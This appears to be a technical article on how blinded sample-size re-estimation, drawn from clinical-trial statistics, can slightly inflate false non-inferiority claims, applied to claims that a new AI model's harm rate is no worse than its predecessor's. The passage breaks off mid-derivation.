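# Blinded sample-size re-estimation and false claims that a new AI model is as safe as its predecessor

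## Equivalence tests, sample size and blinded review

Blinded sample-size re-estimation is a procedure, developed for clinical trials, for changing the size of an experiment while it is under way. Partway through a trial, statisticians look at the outcomes so far, without knowing which patient received which treatment, and use the spread of those outcomes to work out how many more patients they need. The procedure does almost no damage to the reliability of the final test in trials that ask whether a new treatment beats an old one, as most do. But it can make a false conclusion somewhat more likely when the aim is to show that a new treatment is about as good as an old one.

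AI developers face a similar comparison when they release a new model and want to make a parity claim, a statement that the model is as safe as its predecessor or no less safe. Evaluators send both models a large number of test prompts, and a grader marks each output as harmful or not. A model's harm rate is the share of its test runs that produce an output marked as harmful. Evaluators who discover midway that they planned too few runs may add more, and they may decide how many from the combined results of both models. Nobody appears to have published a study of how this affects parity claims, so the answer has to come from the drug-trial results and from calculation.

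### Finding no difference and showing parity

The usual significance test starts from a null hypothesis of no difference, which the analyst rejects only if the data would be surprising if it were true. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) defines a type I error in this setting as a statistically significant result when no real effect exists. The test limits the risk of that error but does not similarly limit the risk of missing a real effect. If the analyst fails to reject the null hypothesis, the two groups may be alike, or the experiment may have been too small to tell them apart.

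Suppose the predecessor's true harm rate is 5% and the new model's is 10%. With 100 runs of each, a standard two-sided test at the 5% level detects the doubling only about 27% of the time (by the normal approximation). In the other 73% of cases, the evaluators could truthfully report "no significant difference". A typical result would be 5 harmful outputs from the predecessor and 10 from the new model, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the increase of −2.3 to +12.3 percentage points. An evaluator who hoped to find no difference could make that result more likely by doing fewer runs.

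A non-inferiority test removes that incentive by reversing the null hypothesis. The evaluators first fix a margin, m, the largest increase in harm rate that they would still count as "no worse". The null hypothesis is that the new model is worse by at least m, and they claim parity only if they can reject it. They test this by checking whether the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the increase is below m. In the example with 100 runs each, that upper end is about 11 points, so with a margin of 2 points the evaluators could not claim parity.

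An equivalence test is stricter than a non-inferiority test. In its common form, TOST ("two one-sided tests"), the analyst must reject both an increase of m or more and a decrease of m or more. This suits generic drugs, where too high a dose in the blood can be as bad as too low a dose. It suits harm rates less well, because a new model that produced far fewer harmful outputs than its predecessor would fail the test. "No worse" is a non-inferiority claim, which is usually the one that matters for safety. "The same" is an equivalence claim, and so, read strictly, is "comparable".

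Statistical methods cannot determine the margin m, so whoever sets it has to decide how much extra harm would still count as no increase. If the harm rate is 5%, a margin of two percentage points lets it rise by up to two fifths, which is 20,000 more harmful outputs for every million prompts like those in the test.

Two probabilities describe how well the test works. The first is the type I error probability, which *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), defines as the highest chance of rejecting the null hypothesis in any scenario where it is true. In a non-inferiority test, those scenarios are all increases in the harm rate of m or more. A false parity claim is most likely when the true increase is exactly m, because a larger increase is easier to detect. The probability of a parity claim at this boundary is the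 false parity rate, which the evaluators normally set at 5%. The second probability, power, is the chance of a parity claim when the two models have the same harm rate. A high false parity rate exposes users to a worse model, while low power mostly hurts the developer, who may be unable to claim parity even when it is true.

### How many runs a parity claim needs

To derive the number of runs, we assume that both models have harm rate p and that each has n independent runs. A single yes-or-no result has variance p(1−p), so the difference between the models' observed harm rates has variance 2p(1−p)/n. The standard error, SE, is the square root of this variance.

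The evaluators make the claim if the observed increase plus 1.645 × SE is below m. The number 1.645 comes from the normal distribution, which lies more than 1.645 standard errors below its centre 5% of the time. At the boundary the observed increase centres on m, so the evaluators make a false claim 5% of the time. If the models are in fact equal, the observed increase centres on zero, and a claim has 90% probability when the cut-off, m − 1.645 × SE, sits 1.282 standard errors above zero. Hence m = (1.645 + 1.282) × SE. Squaring both sides and solving for n gives

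n = K × 2p(1−p)/m², with K = (1.645 + 1.282)² = 8.57.

For a harm rate of 5% and a margin of 2 points, the required sample size is K × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² = 237.5K, or about 2,035 runs per model. With that many runs, an observed rise from 5.0% to 5.5% supports a claim of parity because the upper end of the interval is about 1.65 points, but a rise to 6.0% puts the upper end at about 2.2 points, which exceeds the margin. If the new model were truly 3 points worse, the evaluators would wrongly claim parity only about 0.2% of the time.

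The required sample size depends heavily on p, which evaluators often know only roughly before they start, especially with a new set of prompts. The figures below apply the formula with the margin held at 2 points and show what happens if an evaluator keeps the original 2,035 runs.

| True harm rate of both models | Runs needed per model | Power with 2,035 runs per model |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 840 | above 99% |
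| 5% | about 2,035 | 90% |
| 10% | about 3,855 | 68% |
| 20% | about 6,855 | 48% |

If the rate is actually 10%, nearly a third of new models that are exactly as safe as their predecessors would fail the test. If it is 2%, the evaluators will have done more than twice the runs and grading they needed. In both cases, the planner would want to correct the sample size midway.

The planner chooses the other inputs in advance. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the sample size, to about 8,140 per model at a 5% harm rate. At the original 2-point margin, an equivalence test with the same power needs K = (1.645 + 1.645)² = 10.82, or about 2,570 per model. According to the FDA, drug trials typically use a one-sided significance level of 2.5%. This stricter level raises K for the non-inferiority test to 10.51, which requires about 2,495 per model.

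### The internal pilot

Statisticians call a quantity like p a nuisance parameter because the experiment isn't meant to study it, but the required sample size depends on it. In trials that measure something on a scale, such as blood pressure, the nuisance parameter is the variance of the measurements. In *A Two-Sample Test for a Linear Hypothesis...* (1945), Charles Stein estimated the variance from a first sample and used the estimate to set the size of the second. His final test used the mean of all the data but only the first sample's variance, which kept the type I error rate exact for normally distributed measurements. Ignoring the later patients' data when estimating the variance is a serious drawback in a large trial. Janet Wittes and Erica Brittain proposed a more practical version in *The Role of Internal Pilot Studies in Increasing the Efficiency of Clinical Trials* (1990). They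 treated the first patients as a pilot study inside the trial, used their results to set the final sample size, and included those results in an ordinary analysis at the end. In *Sample Size Re-estimation Without Unblinding for Normally Distributed Outcomes with Unknown Variance* (1992), Lawrence Gould and Weichung Shih showed how to estimate the variance without revealing which treatment each patient had received.

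Stage one is the data collected before the reset, and stage two is the data collected after it. The ordinary final analysis tests the hypothesis partly on stage-one data, which were already used to choose the sample size. This can raise the error rate even when no one intends to cheat. If the stage-one results show too little spread by chance, the planner adds few patients, and the misleadingly low spread then weighs heavily in the final variance estimate. Wittes, Schabenberger and colleagues (1999), in *Internal pilot studies I*, calculated the error rate for trials that resize on unblinded data and finish with the usual t-test. They varied the timing of the reset, the effect size the trial was meant to detect, and the error in the first guess at the variance. The increase was often negligible, especially when the rule only allowed the trial to grow, but some combinations gave a noticeable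 increase when the trial could also shrink.

### Blinded and unblinded review

In an unblinded review, the analyst knows which arm of the trial each result belongs to, and so can compute the variance within each arm and see which arm is ahead. In a blinded review, the analyst has only the combined data and computes a pooled variance, which here means the variance of all results treated as one group. (Many textbooks use "pooled variance" for the average of the variances within the arms, which requires the labels.) For harm rates, the pooled figure is the overall share of harmful outputs. If 2,000 stage-one runs, 1,000 for each model, produce 200 harmful outputs, the reviewer puts 10% into the formula and resets the sample size to 3,855 per model, without learning whether the split was 100 and 100 or 60 and 140.

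FDA prefers the terms "comparative" and "non-comparative" to "unblinded" and "blinded" because people confuse what the staff know with what the rule for changing the sample size uses. A review that separates the results into groups A and B is comparative even if no one has said which group is which. By the same standard, a review of two AI models would be comparative if the reviewer saw a separate harm rate for each, even if the models' names were hidden.

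*Adaptive designs in clinical trials* (Pallmann, Bedding and colleagues, 2018) describes blinded sample-size re-estimation in CARISA, a trial that compared two doses of the drug ranolazine with a placebo by measuring how long patients with severe chronic angina could exercise on a treadmill. The investigators calculated that they needed 462 patients for 90% power, and raised the target to 577 to allow for dropouts. After 231 patients had completed 12 weeks, a planned blinded review found a standard deviation well above the assumed one. The investigators raised the target by 40%, to 810, and eventually enrolled 823. Both doses gave a significant improvement. Blinded review also works when outcomes are categories rather than measurements. FDA gives the example of a trial of the drug eliprodil for severe head injury, which had three possible outcomes for each patient. The pooled proportions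 led to an increase from 400 patients to 450.

Trialists prefer blinding partly because people behave differently once they know which treatment is ahead. Investigators who hear that a treatment looks weak may try less hard to keep patients in the trial, and the resulting damage cannot be adjusted for afterwards. Early comparisons are also unstable. Ciolino and colleagues simulated a trial of a treatment with no effect. About 41% of the way through, with 143 patients per arm, there were 45 successes in one arm and 29 in the other, a "significant" difference (p = 0.042). By the end, the same gap of 16 patients had a p-value of 0.212. AI evaluations have no patients to retain, so part of this worry does not apply to them. But graders can still become stricter or more lenient, and evaluators can reconsider which prompts belong in the test, once they know which model is ahead.

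There is also a mathematical reason for blinding, and it applies to AI models as much as to drugs. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common guidelines, discusses it in *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025). If a sponsor resizes a trial according to the estimated treatment effect and then analyses the data without adjusting for the resizing, the type I error probability can more than double. Anyone who knows the resizing rule can also work backwards from the new sample size to the estimated effect.

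### Regulators' guidance on blinded review

In 2019, FDA said that the type I error probability rises little, if at all, when a sponsor plans a design change in advance and uses only non-comparative data to make it. FDA wants the exact resizing rule in writing before the trial starts, because otherwise no one can be sure that knowledge of the comparative results did not influence the new size. PANDA's *Sample Size Re-estimation (SSR)*, part of an online guide to adaptive trials at the University of Sheffield, similarly reports a negligible increase in error for both continuous and yes-or-no outcomes. It concludes that analysts generally need no correction if stage one is reasonably large. Its advice does not distinguish between superiority and non-inferiority trials.

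The FDA notes that blinded sample-size re-estimation may cause limited inflation of the type I error probability in non-inferiority or equivalence tests, and it asks sponsors to evaluate how large the inflation is in their own case.

ICH recommends using blinded data when re-estimating sample size from a nuisance parameter, and fixing the rule and the minimum and maximum size beforehand. It accepts the conventional final test, with justification, in cases such as a reasonably large two-arm superiority trial with a continuous outcome. It gives a two-arm non-inferiority trial with a continuous outcome as an example where the conventional test may raise the type I error probability and "different approaches are needed". This goes further than FDA, which had asked only for an evaluation. ICH does not name the approaches, because specific statistical methods are outside the scope of E20. Neither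 body mentions a non-inferiority trial with yes-or-no outcomes, which is the closest match to a comparison of harm rates.

E20 may still change. ICH endorsed it as a draft for consultation in June 2025. In *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*, its account of the June 2026 assembly, the Swiss regulator Swissmedic lists only an annex on good clinical practice as newly final. Until ICH agrees on a final version, existing regional guidance, including FDA's, remains valid. Neither FDA nor ICH quantifies the inflation, for which FDA cites a 2003 paper by the statisticians Tim Friede and Meinhard Kieser.

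## A drug trial whose size is reset from the pooled variance

The 2003 paper that FDA cites, *Blinded sample size reassessment in non-inferiority and equivalence trials* (Friede and Kieser), seems to be the first to report the problem. Earlier calculations of the effect of blinded resizing covered only superiority trials, which test whether one treatment beats another, and found no increase in the type I error rate. The 2003 paper extended the calculation to trials that aim to show similarity and "surprisingly" found error rates above the nominal level. Reviewers in both kinds of trial see the same unlabelled data and can use the same formula, but in a non-inferiority trial the error rate matters at the boundary, where the treatments really do differ, and that difference adds to the pooled variance.

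### What goes into the pooled variance

Suppose investigators compare a new blood-pressure drug with an old one. Within each arm, patients' readings have a standard deviation of 10 mmHg. Higher readings are worse, and the non-inferiority margin m is 5 mmHg, or half a standard deviation. The investigators review the pooled data after 40 patients per arm. Suppose the new drug is in fact 5 mmHg worse, so the true difference equals the margin and any claim of non-inferiority is false.

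To compute the pooled variance, the reviewer takes each patient's distance from the overall mean, squares it, adds up the squares and divides by the number of patients minus one. Glimm, Yau and Woehling (2019), in *Blinded sample size re-estimation in equivalence testing*, split this sum of squares into two parts. With n₁ patients per arm in stage one and an observed difference d between the arms' averages,

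total sum of squares = within-arm sum of squares + (n₁/2) × d².

The second part arises because each arm's average lies d/2 from the overall mean, which adds (d/2)² for each of the 2n₁ patients. When the measurements are normally distributed, the two parts are independent. On average, the pooled variance exceeds the true within-arm variance by about a quarter of the squared true difference.

The reviewer cannot separate the two parts without the treatment labels, so both go into the sample size formula. This is the formula for harm rates with the pooled variance V in place of p(1−p): n = K × 2V/m², with K = 8.57 for 90% power. In the figures below, the within-arm sum of squares stays at its average of 7,800 and only the observed difference changes.

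| Observed difference in stage one | Part due to the difference | Pooled variance | New sample size per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mmHg (new drug looks better than it is) | 80 | 99.7 | about 68 |
| 5 mmHg (the true difference) | 500 | 105.1 | about 72 |
| 8 mmHg (new drug looks worse than it is) | 1,280 | 114.9 | about 79 |

In nearly one trial in five, the stage-one difference will be at least 3 mmHg from the true difference by chance, so results like those in the first and last rows are not rare.

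### How resizing favours a false claim

When chance makes the new drug look better than it is, the pooled variance tends to be low and the investigators add few patients, so the early data make up a large share of the final result. When chance makes the drug look worse than it is, the investigators tend to add more patients, and the new data move the estimate back towards the true effect.

In the example, stage one supplies 59% of the final data after a lucky start and 51% after an unlucky one. The stage-one error is 3 mmHg in both cases, but in the final estimate it shrinks to about 1.75 mmHg after the lucky start and about 1.5 mmHg after the unlucky one. The errors no longer cancel, so the average of the two final estimates is about 0.1 mmHg too favourable to the new drug. Posch, Klinglmueller and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation after blinded sample size reassessment*, prove more generally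 that if the final sample size rises with the pooled variance and the treatments truly differ, the final estimate of the difference is, on average, too close to zero.

The bias is small because the pooled variance predicts the observed difference poorly. In the example, the within-arm sum of squares has a standard deviation of about 1,250 from one trial to the next, which is more than the gap between 80 and 1,280. A low pooled variance usually occurs because the patients happened to be alike, and only sometimes because the arms had similar averages.

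We can measure how closely the two move together by writing the observed difference as d = m + e, where e is the chance error. Squaring gives d² = m² + 2me + e². The term m² is constant, and e² is the same for lucky and unlucky errors of equal size. Only 2me distinguishes between them, and it grows with the margin. If s is the margin in standard deviations, the correlation at the boundary between the pooled variance and the observed difference works out as

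ρ ≈ s / √(2 + s²).

For a margin of half a standard deviation, ρ is one third.

To find out where the additional false claims come from, Glimm and colleagues simulated 100,000 equivalence trials with 15 patients per arm in stage one and a true difference equal to the margin, which they set at one standard deviation. They compared testing at once with resizing from the pooled variance and then testing all the data. In 2.3% of the trials, the pooled variance was so low that the formula gave no increase in sample size. Of these trials, 46% ended in a false rejection, but resizing did not cause these errors, since both procedures used the same 15 patients per arm.

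The excess false claims came from trials with a high pooled variance. Without resizing, these trials almost never produced a false claim, and their low error rate offset the high rate in the other trials to give 5% overall. Resizing added patients to them, which gave them another chance to produce a false claim and raised the overall rate to 5.83%. Trials that stopped early on a lucky result did not cause the increase, because they would have made the same errors at a fixed size.

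### Why superiority trials escape

In a superiority trial the null hypothesis is no difference, so the margin is zero and the term 2me disappears. An observed difference of 3 mmHg in the new drug's favour adds as much to the pooled variance as a difference of 3 mmHg against it. The reviewer may therefore learn something about the size of the difference between the arms but not its direction, and the correlation ρ is zero.

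The error rate can still slightly exceed 5% in tiny samples. Glimm and Läuter (2013), in *Some Notes on Blinded Sample Size Re-Estimation*, simulated ten million runs of a simplified test that starts with two observations and adds two more unless the total variance is very low. The error rate was 5.42%. With five observations in each stage, it was 5.08%. They argue that earlier calculations could have missed this excess by using an approximate distribution for one component of the test statistic. They still consider the method safe in practice for superiority trials because the excess is so small and occurs only in such small samples.

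Two papers support that conclusion. *Blinded Sample Size Re-estimation Accounting for Uncertainty in Mid-trial Estimation* (Maeda, Hattori and Friede, 2026) calculates error rates for four ways of resizing a superiority trial with a nominal level of 2.5%. The rates stayed between about 2.4% and 2.5%, even when stage one had only two patients per arm. *A Unified Framework for Robust Blinded Sample Size Re-estimation* (Xu, Li and Friede, 2026) proves that the error rate approaches the nominal level in large samples for a broad class of outcomes, including measurements, yes-or-no results and counts. In its simulations of normally distributed data without outliers, the rate was 2.4% to 2.6% with the usual pooled variance and about 2.7% when the reviewer used the labels to compute the variance within each arm. So in a superiority trial, the pooled variance can control the error rate better than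 the within-arm variance.

All these results assume that the reviewer uses only the main outcome. *Maximum type I error rate inflation from sample size reassessment* (Żebrowska, Posch and Magirr, 2015) shows that using blinded data on a second outcome can raise the error rate.

### Shifting the data by the margin

Glimm and Läuter also explain the difference between the two kinds of trial by subtracting the 5 mmHg margin from every reading in the new drug's arm. If the new drug is exactly 5 mmHg worse, the two arms then have the same true average. Testing the original data for non-inferiority is the same as testing the shifted data for superiority, because a drug that is less than 5 mmHg worse in the original data is better in the shifted data.

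A properly blinded review of this superiority test would use the pooled variance of the shifted data. But nobody can shift one arm without knowing which patients belong to it, so the reviewer uses the pooled variance of the original data instead. In the notation used here, the two are related by

original pooled variance = shifted pooled variance + [n₁/(2n₁ − 1)] × (m × d − m²/2).

The last term contains d, the observed difference between the treatments. In the blood-pressure example, the shifted data have the same pooled variance whether the observed difference is 2 mmHg or 8 mmHg, because both are 3 mmHg from the true difference. The original pooled variance is about 15 units higher when the observed difference is 8 mmHg. The sample size therefore depends on the observed difference, just as it would in an unblinded review, even though no one has seen it. Glimm and Läuter conclude that blinded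 resizing of a non-inferiority trial is equivalent to unblinded resizing of a superiority trial.

The same argument shows that the error rate falls below the nominal rate when the investigators want to prove that a drug is better than its rival by at least some amount. At the boundary of that test the drug really is better, and a lucky result makes the arms look further apart, which raises the pooled variance. The investigators then add more patients after good luck than after bad, which makes a false claim less likely. Some resizing methods subtract a constant from the pooled variance to allow for an assumed difference. This does not help because, as Glimm and colleagues note, the adjusted variance is still linked to the observed difference.

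Blinded and unblinded resizing are equivalent in kind, but the size of their effects can be very different. An unblinded reviewer can respond directly to the estimated difference, whereas a blinded formula depends on it only through a single term that is often small relative to the noise. Posch and colleagues worked out which blinded resizing rule would bias the estimated difference most. They found that as the true difference grows relative to the standard deviation, this worst bias approaches the worst that an unblinded rule could cause. When two groups are many standard deviations apart, the pooled variance comes almost entirely from the difference between them, so hiding the labels conceals very little.

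### How large the excess is in simulations

The most detailed figures come from Glimm and colleagues, who ran one million simulated trials for each combination of settings. They generated normally distributed results with a standard deviation of 1 and a true difference equal to the margin. They then resized each trial for an equivalence test with a nominal error rate of 5% and 90% power. Stage one ranged from 10 patients per arm upwards, and the margin from 0.05 to 1.5 standard deviations. The highest error rates, when nothing limited the number of patients in stage two, were:

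| Patients per arm in stage one | Highest type I error rate | Margin at which it occurred (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.26% | 1.20 |
| 15 | 5.78% | 0.95 |
| 30 | 5.45% | 0.75 |
| 60 | 5.23% | 0.55 |
| 80 | 5.18% | 0.45 |

The rates for a non-inferiority test are very slightly higher. With a million runs, the random error in each rate is about 0.02 percentage points, so even the excess at 80 per arm is real.

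These are peak error rates, and most margins give lower ones. With a very strict margin, such as 0.05 standard deviations, the average trial needs so many patients (nearly 9,000 per arm) that stage one hardly matters. With a very generous margin, stage one is already large enough and the investigators add nobody. The error rate returns to about 5% in both cases, because the final size no longer varies in a way that affects the result. In a trial with 15 patients per arm in stage one and a final size between 18 and 30, the rate exceeded 5% only for margins from about 0.70 to 1.25 standard deviations.

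An equivalence test also protects somewhat against false claims in a way that a non-inferiority test does not, because both of its one-sided tests must succeed. If the trial is too small for that, the investigators will rarely claim equivalence, whether or not the treatments are equivalent, so this protection is not a good reason to prefer a small trial.

Posch and colleagues studied superiority trials, but their results also provide a check here. They measured how often a one-sided 97.5% confidence bound fails to cover the true difference after blinded resizing. If the true difference equals the non-inferiority margin, a trial falsely claims non-inferiority exactly when the upper bound falls below that difference. The bound's failure rate is therefore also the error rate of a non-inferiority test with the same resizing rule. Across a wide range of true differences and standard deviations,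 the highest failure rate they found, nominally 2.5%, was about 4.9% with two patients per arm in stage one and 2.8% with 50.

They also recalculated a real trial of a kava extract for anxiety as if its investigators had resized it after 15 patients per arm. The trial's design was ordinary, yet in the worst case the bound would have failed 3.2% of the time, more than a quarter above the nominal rate.

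Other designs give similar results. Golkowski, Friede and Kieser (2014), in *Blinded sample size re-estimation in crossover bioequivalence trials*, found some inflation when each patient takes both versions of a drug in turn. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in three-arm trials with 'gold standard' design* (2016) reports a slight excess in non-inferiority trials that compare a new treatment with an established one and a placebo.

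### A rule whose excess does not fade

In the simulations above, the excess shrinks as stage one grows. Glimm and colleagues constructed a different rule to show that it doesn't have to. Under their rule, the investigators stop and test at once if the observed pooled variance is at or below its expected value. Otherwise, they recruit so many more patients that stage one becomes almost irrelevant.

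With 12 patients per arm and a margin of half a standard deviation, the pooled variance falls at or below the threshold in 59.5% of trials, and 6.74% of these end in a false claim of non-inferiority. In the other 40.5%, the new data far outweigh the old and the error rate is about 5%. The overall rate is 0.595 × 6.74% + 0.405 × 5% = 6.03%. Without resizing, the trials above the threshold would have had an error rate of about 2.4%, which would have kept the overall rate at 5%.

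| Patients per arm in stage one | Error rate, non-inferiority | Error rate, equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6.03% | 2.12% |
| 24 | 6.12% | 4.10% |
| 40 | 6.17% | 6.03% |

The non-inferiority rate rises slightly as stage one grows and would level off at about 6.3% under the normal approximation. The equivalence rate starts low because 12 patients per arm are too few to rule out differences in both directions. It catches up with the non-inferiority rate when the trial is large enough to do so.

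This seems to contradict Glimm and Läuter, who say that blinded resizing always keeps to the nominal error rate in very large samples. They argue that the pooled variance settles on a fixed value as stage one grows, so any rule based on it ends up with a fixed sample size. But the threshold here is exactly that value. However large stage one is, the pooled variance falls just below the threshold about half the time and just above it otherwise, and the investigators make a completely different decision in each case. Xu and colleagues exclude such rules from their proof by assuming that the required sample size changes smoothly with the estimate.

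Few investigators would choose this rule deliberately. But they could adopt something close to it by accident if they agreed to stop when the variance looked "about as expected" and otherwise to recruit as many patients as the budget allowed.

### A first-order approximation

If a rule changes the sample size smoothly, we can estimate the excess without simulation. The approximation below is our own and assumes that the final sample size is proportional to the pooled variance and that the pooled variance varies fairly little by chance.

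Let Z be the final observed difference minus the margin, divided by its standard error. When the true difference equals the margin, the investigators make a false claim if Z is below −z, where z = 1.645 for a 5% test. Z then averages zero in a trial of fixed size.

The final difference is a weighted average of the two stages. If n is the final number of patients per arm, then

Z = √(n₁/n) × Z₁ + √(1 − n₁/n) × Z₂,

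where Z₁ and Z₂ are the chance errors of stage one and stage two, each in its own standard errors. The stage-two error averages zero whatever happened in stage one. The average of Z is therefore the average of √(n₁/n) × Z₁, which would also be zero if n did not depend on the stage-one data.

But n does depend on them. Let c be the relative spread of the pooled variance, meaning its standard deviation divided by its mean, and let U be the number of standard deviations by which the pooled variance exceeds its mean in a given trial. The final sample size is then 1 + cU times its average. If t is the share of the average final sample that comes from stage one, the weight on stage one is

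√(n₁/n) ≈ √t × (1 − ½cU).

Multiplying this by Z₁ and averaging makes the first term vanish, because Z₁ averages zero. The average of U × Z₁ is the correlation ρ, so Z now averages −½ρc√t. Resizing shifts the whole distribution of results slightly towards a claim, without changing its spread to first order.

A small shift raises the probability of a result below −z by the size of the shift times φ(z), the height of the normal curve at z. Hence

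excess ≈ ½ × φ(z) × ρ × c × √t,

where φ(z) is 0.103 for a 5% test.

In the blood-pressure trial, ρ is 0.33 and c is about 0.16. The average final size is about 73 patients per arm, so t is 40/73 and √t is 0.74. The distribution moves by about 0.02 standard errors. The excess is 0.5 × 0.103 × 0.33 × 0.16 × 0.74 = 0.002, so the error rate is about 5.2% instead of 5%.

To compare the approximation with the simulations of Glimm and colleagues, we need c for any margin. The decomposition of the sum of squares gives

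c ≈ 2√(2(2 + s²)) / ((4 + s²)√n₁).

The average final size comes from their own sample size formula.

| Patients per arm in stage one | Average final size per arm | Approximation | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 5.7% | 6.26% |
| 15 | 30 | 5.5% | 5.78% |
| 30 | 44 | 5.4% | 5.45% |
| 60 | 77 | 5.2% | 5.23% |
| 80 | 112 | 5.1% | 5.18% |

The approximation agrees well from about 30 patients per arm, but with 10 per arm it captures little more than half of the excess. At that size the pooled variance varies by about 30% from trial to trial, which is too much for a method that assumes small changes, and the uncertainty in the final variance estimate also matters. The approximation is therefore unsafe as an upper limit in small trials.

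Putting the expressions for ρ, c and t together gives a simpler form:

excess ≈ √2 × φ(z) × s / ((4 + s²)√n).

The size of stage one cancels out to first order. A larger stage one makes the pooled variance more precise, so the final size varies less, but it also gives the stage-one data more weight in the final result. The simulated peaks still fall as stage one grows because a large stage one already has enough patients for the generous margins at which the excess would be greatest. Resizing changes the trial only at stricter margins, which require more patients.

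For a given margin, the excess is inversely proportional to the square root of the final sample size. In practice it falls faster, because a large required sample usually means that the margin is small relative to the standard deviation. A non-inferiority trial with a margin of 0.3 standard deviations and 90% power needs about 195 patients per arm, and its error rate after blinded resizing would be about 5.08%.

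### Whether the excess is acceptable

Researchers broadly agree about the mechanism but disagree about how much it matters. In 2003, Friede and Kieser called the excess "negligible for most practical situations". They added that investigators must still consider each trial separately and cannot answer a regulator's concerns about the error rate merely by pointing out that the data were blinded.

In a later talk, *Sample Size Reestimation in Non-Inferiority Trials* (2008), Friede and Kieser plotted error rates between 5.0% and 5.3% for a margin of 0.3 standard deviations and described the inflation as small. Even so, their depression trial example included a version with the nominal level cut from 2.5% to 2.36% to control the error. In *Blinded sample size re-estimation in superiority and noninferiority trials* (2013), they recommended the ordinary pooled variance. The alternative they tested,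 which uses information about the randomisation blocks, gave more variable sample sizes and could reduce the power of non-inferiority trials.

In the same year, Glimm and Läuter concluded the opposite. They wrote that because blinded resizing of a non-inferiority trial is equivalent to unblinded resizing of a superiority trial, it is "not an acceptable method in confirmatory clinical trials", the trials that sponsors use as their main evidence for approval. Their wording also covers superiority trials, but they had just called the method safe for those. Their shifted-data argument proves that the problem exists and shows its direction, but it doesn't show that the problem is large. They would need to show that to call the method unacceptable, unless the error rate must never exceed its nominal level.

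Glimm later softened his position. In the 2019 paper, he and two colleagues at the drug company Sandoz call the excess "non-negligible" but accept blinded resizing if stage one is reasonably large and the protocol limits the final sample size. Under these conditions, the error rate in their simulations stayed within 5.3%. The journal version, *Type I Error Inflation of Blinded Sample Size Re-Estimation in Equivalence Testing* (Glimm, Yau and Woehling, 2020), presents the problem as one for makers of biosimilars, which are near-copies of existing biological drugs.

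Much of the disagreement arises because people have different trials in mind. Glimm and colleagues concentrate on margins of roughly one standard deviation, where a few dozen patients can be enough and the error rate can approach 6%. A margin of 0.3 standard deviations requires hundreds of patients, and the error rate then exceeds 5% by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Someone who accepts a 5% risk of a false claim seems to have little reason to refuse 5.08%. A rate of 6.26% is harder to accept because it adds one false claim in about every 80 trials at the boundary.

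Very small first stages occur in practice. Maeda and colleagues describe a pancreatitis trial whose investigators reviewed the pooled variance after 12 patients and raised the target from 24 to 65. They also describe a Parkinson's disease trial with a review after 22 patients. Both trials looked for a difference between groups, so the excess described here did not affect them. Investigators who reviewed a non-inferiority trial that early, with a generous margin, could not justify calling the excess negligible.

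In their 2026 papers, Maeda and colleagues calculated error rates only for superiority trials, and Xu and colleagues proved their result only for a null hypothesis of no difference. The 2019 simulations remain the most detailed evidence for a null hypothesis with a margin, but they cover only normally distributed measurements with the same variance in both arms. A yes-or-no outcome does not meet that condition at the boundary of the null hypothesis, because its variance depends on its rate and the two arms have different rates there.

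## A harm-rate run resized from the pooled count of harmful outputs

In a harm-rate run, a blinded reviewer has only the pooled harm rate p, which determines the pooled variance, p(1−p). At the boundary, the new model has the higher harm rate and therefore, when harms are rare, the larger variance. We derived the results below ourselves, assuming that each model gets its own random sample of prompts, so that the two models' results are independent.

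### How the pooled count follows the difference

Suppose the predecessor's harm rate is 1% and the margin m is 2 percentage points, so the new model's harm rate at the boundary is 3%. After 500 runs of each model, the evaluators review the pooled count and put the pooled rate p into the formula n = K × 2p(1−p)/m², with K = 8.57 for 90% power.

| Stage-one result | Harmful outputs, predecessor | Harmful outputs, new model | Pooled rate | New sample size per model |
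|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both as expected | 5 | 15 | 2.0% | about 840 |
| New model looks safer than it is | 5 | 11 | 1.6% | about 675 |
| New model looks worse than it is | 5 | 19 | 2.4% | about 1,000 |
| Predecessor looks worse than it is | 7 | 15 | 2.2% | about 920 |
| Predecessor looks safer than it is | 3 | 15 | 1.8% | about 755 |

Chance errors in the new model's count make a false parity claim more likely, as in the blood-pressure trial, while errors in the predecessor's count make one less likely. When the predecessor produces more harmful outputs than expected, the new model looks better by comparison, but the evaluators then add runs, which dilutes the error.

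The two effects would cancel if the two counts varied equally. Here the new model's count has a standard deviation of about 3.8 and the predecessor's about 2.2, so most of the variation in the pooled count comes from the new model.

To turn this into a correlation, let xN and xP be the stage-one harm rates of the new model and the predecessor, with n₁ runs each. Their variances are vN/n₁ and vP/n₁, where vN and vP are the values of p(1−p) for each model's true rate. The pooled rate is (xN + xP)/2 and the observed difference is xN − xP. The predecessor's rate enters the pooled rate with a plus sign and the difference with a minus sign, so

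covariance = (vN − vP)/(2n₁).

The standard deviation of the pooled rate is √(vN + vP)/(2√n₁), and that of the difference is √(vN + vP)/√n₁. Dividing the covariance by their product gives the correlation at the boundary:

ρ = (vN − vP)/(vN + vP).

The numerator equals m × (1 − pN − pP), where pN and pP are the two true rates. It is zero when the margin is zero, so a superiority test avoids the problem here too. Otherwise it is positive whenever both rates are below one half, as harm rates usually are. In some jailbreak tests both rates are above one half, and the pooled rate and the difference then move in opposite directions. But p(1−p) also falls as p rises, so the sample size still rises and falls with the difference, and the excess reappears.

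In the example, ρ is 0.49. The formula for normally distributed data, ρ ≈ s/√(2 + s²), would give 0.10, because a margin of 2 points is only a seventh of a standard deviation. Simulations with normal data are therefore a poor guide to rare harms.

Removing the blind would not help much. If a reviewer uses the labels only to compute the variance within each arm, that variance is independent of the difference when the data are normal. But with yes-or-no data, the variance within an arm depends on that arm's harm rate, and for rare harms the average of the two variances is almost the same as the pooled variance. The shift described by Glimm and Läuter, which subtracts the margin from every result in one arm, fails for the same reason. It makes the two models' averages equal but not their variances.

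### How large the excess is

For rare harms, p(1−p) is close to p. If r is the new model's boundary rate divided by the predecessor's, the correlation simplifies to

ρ ≈ (r − 1)/(r + 1).

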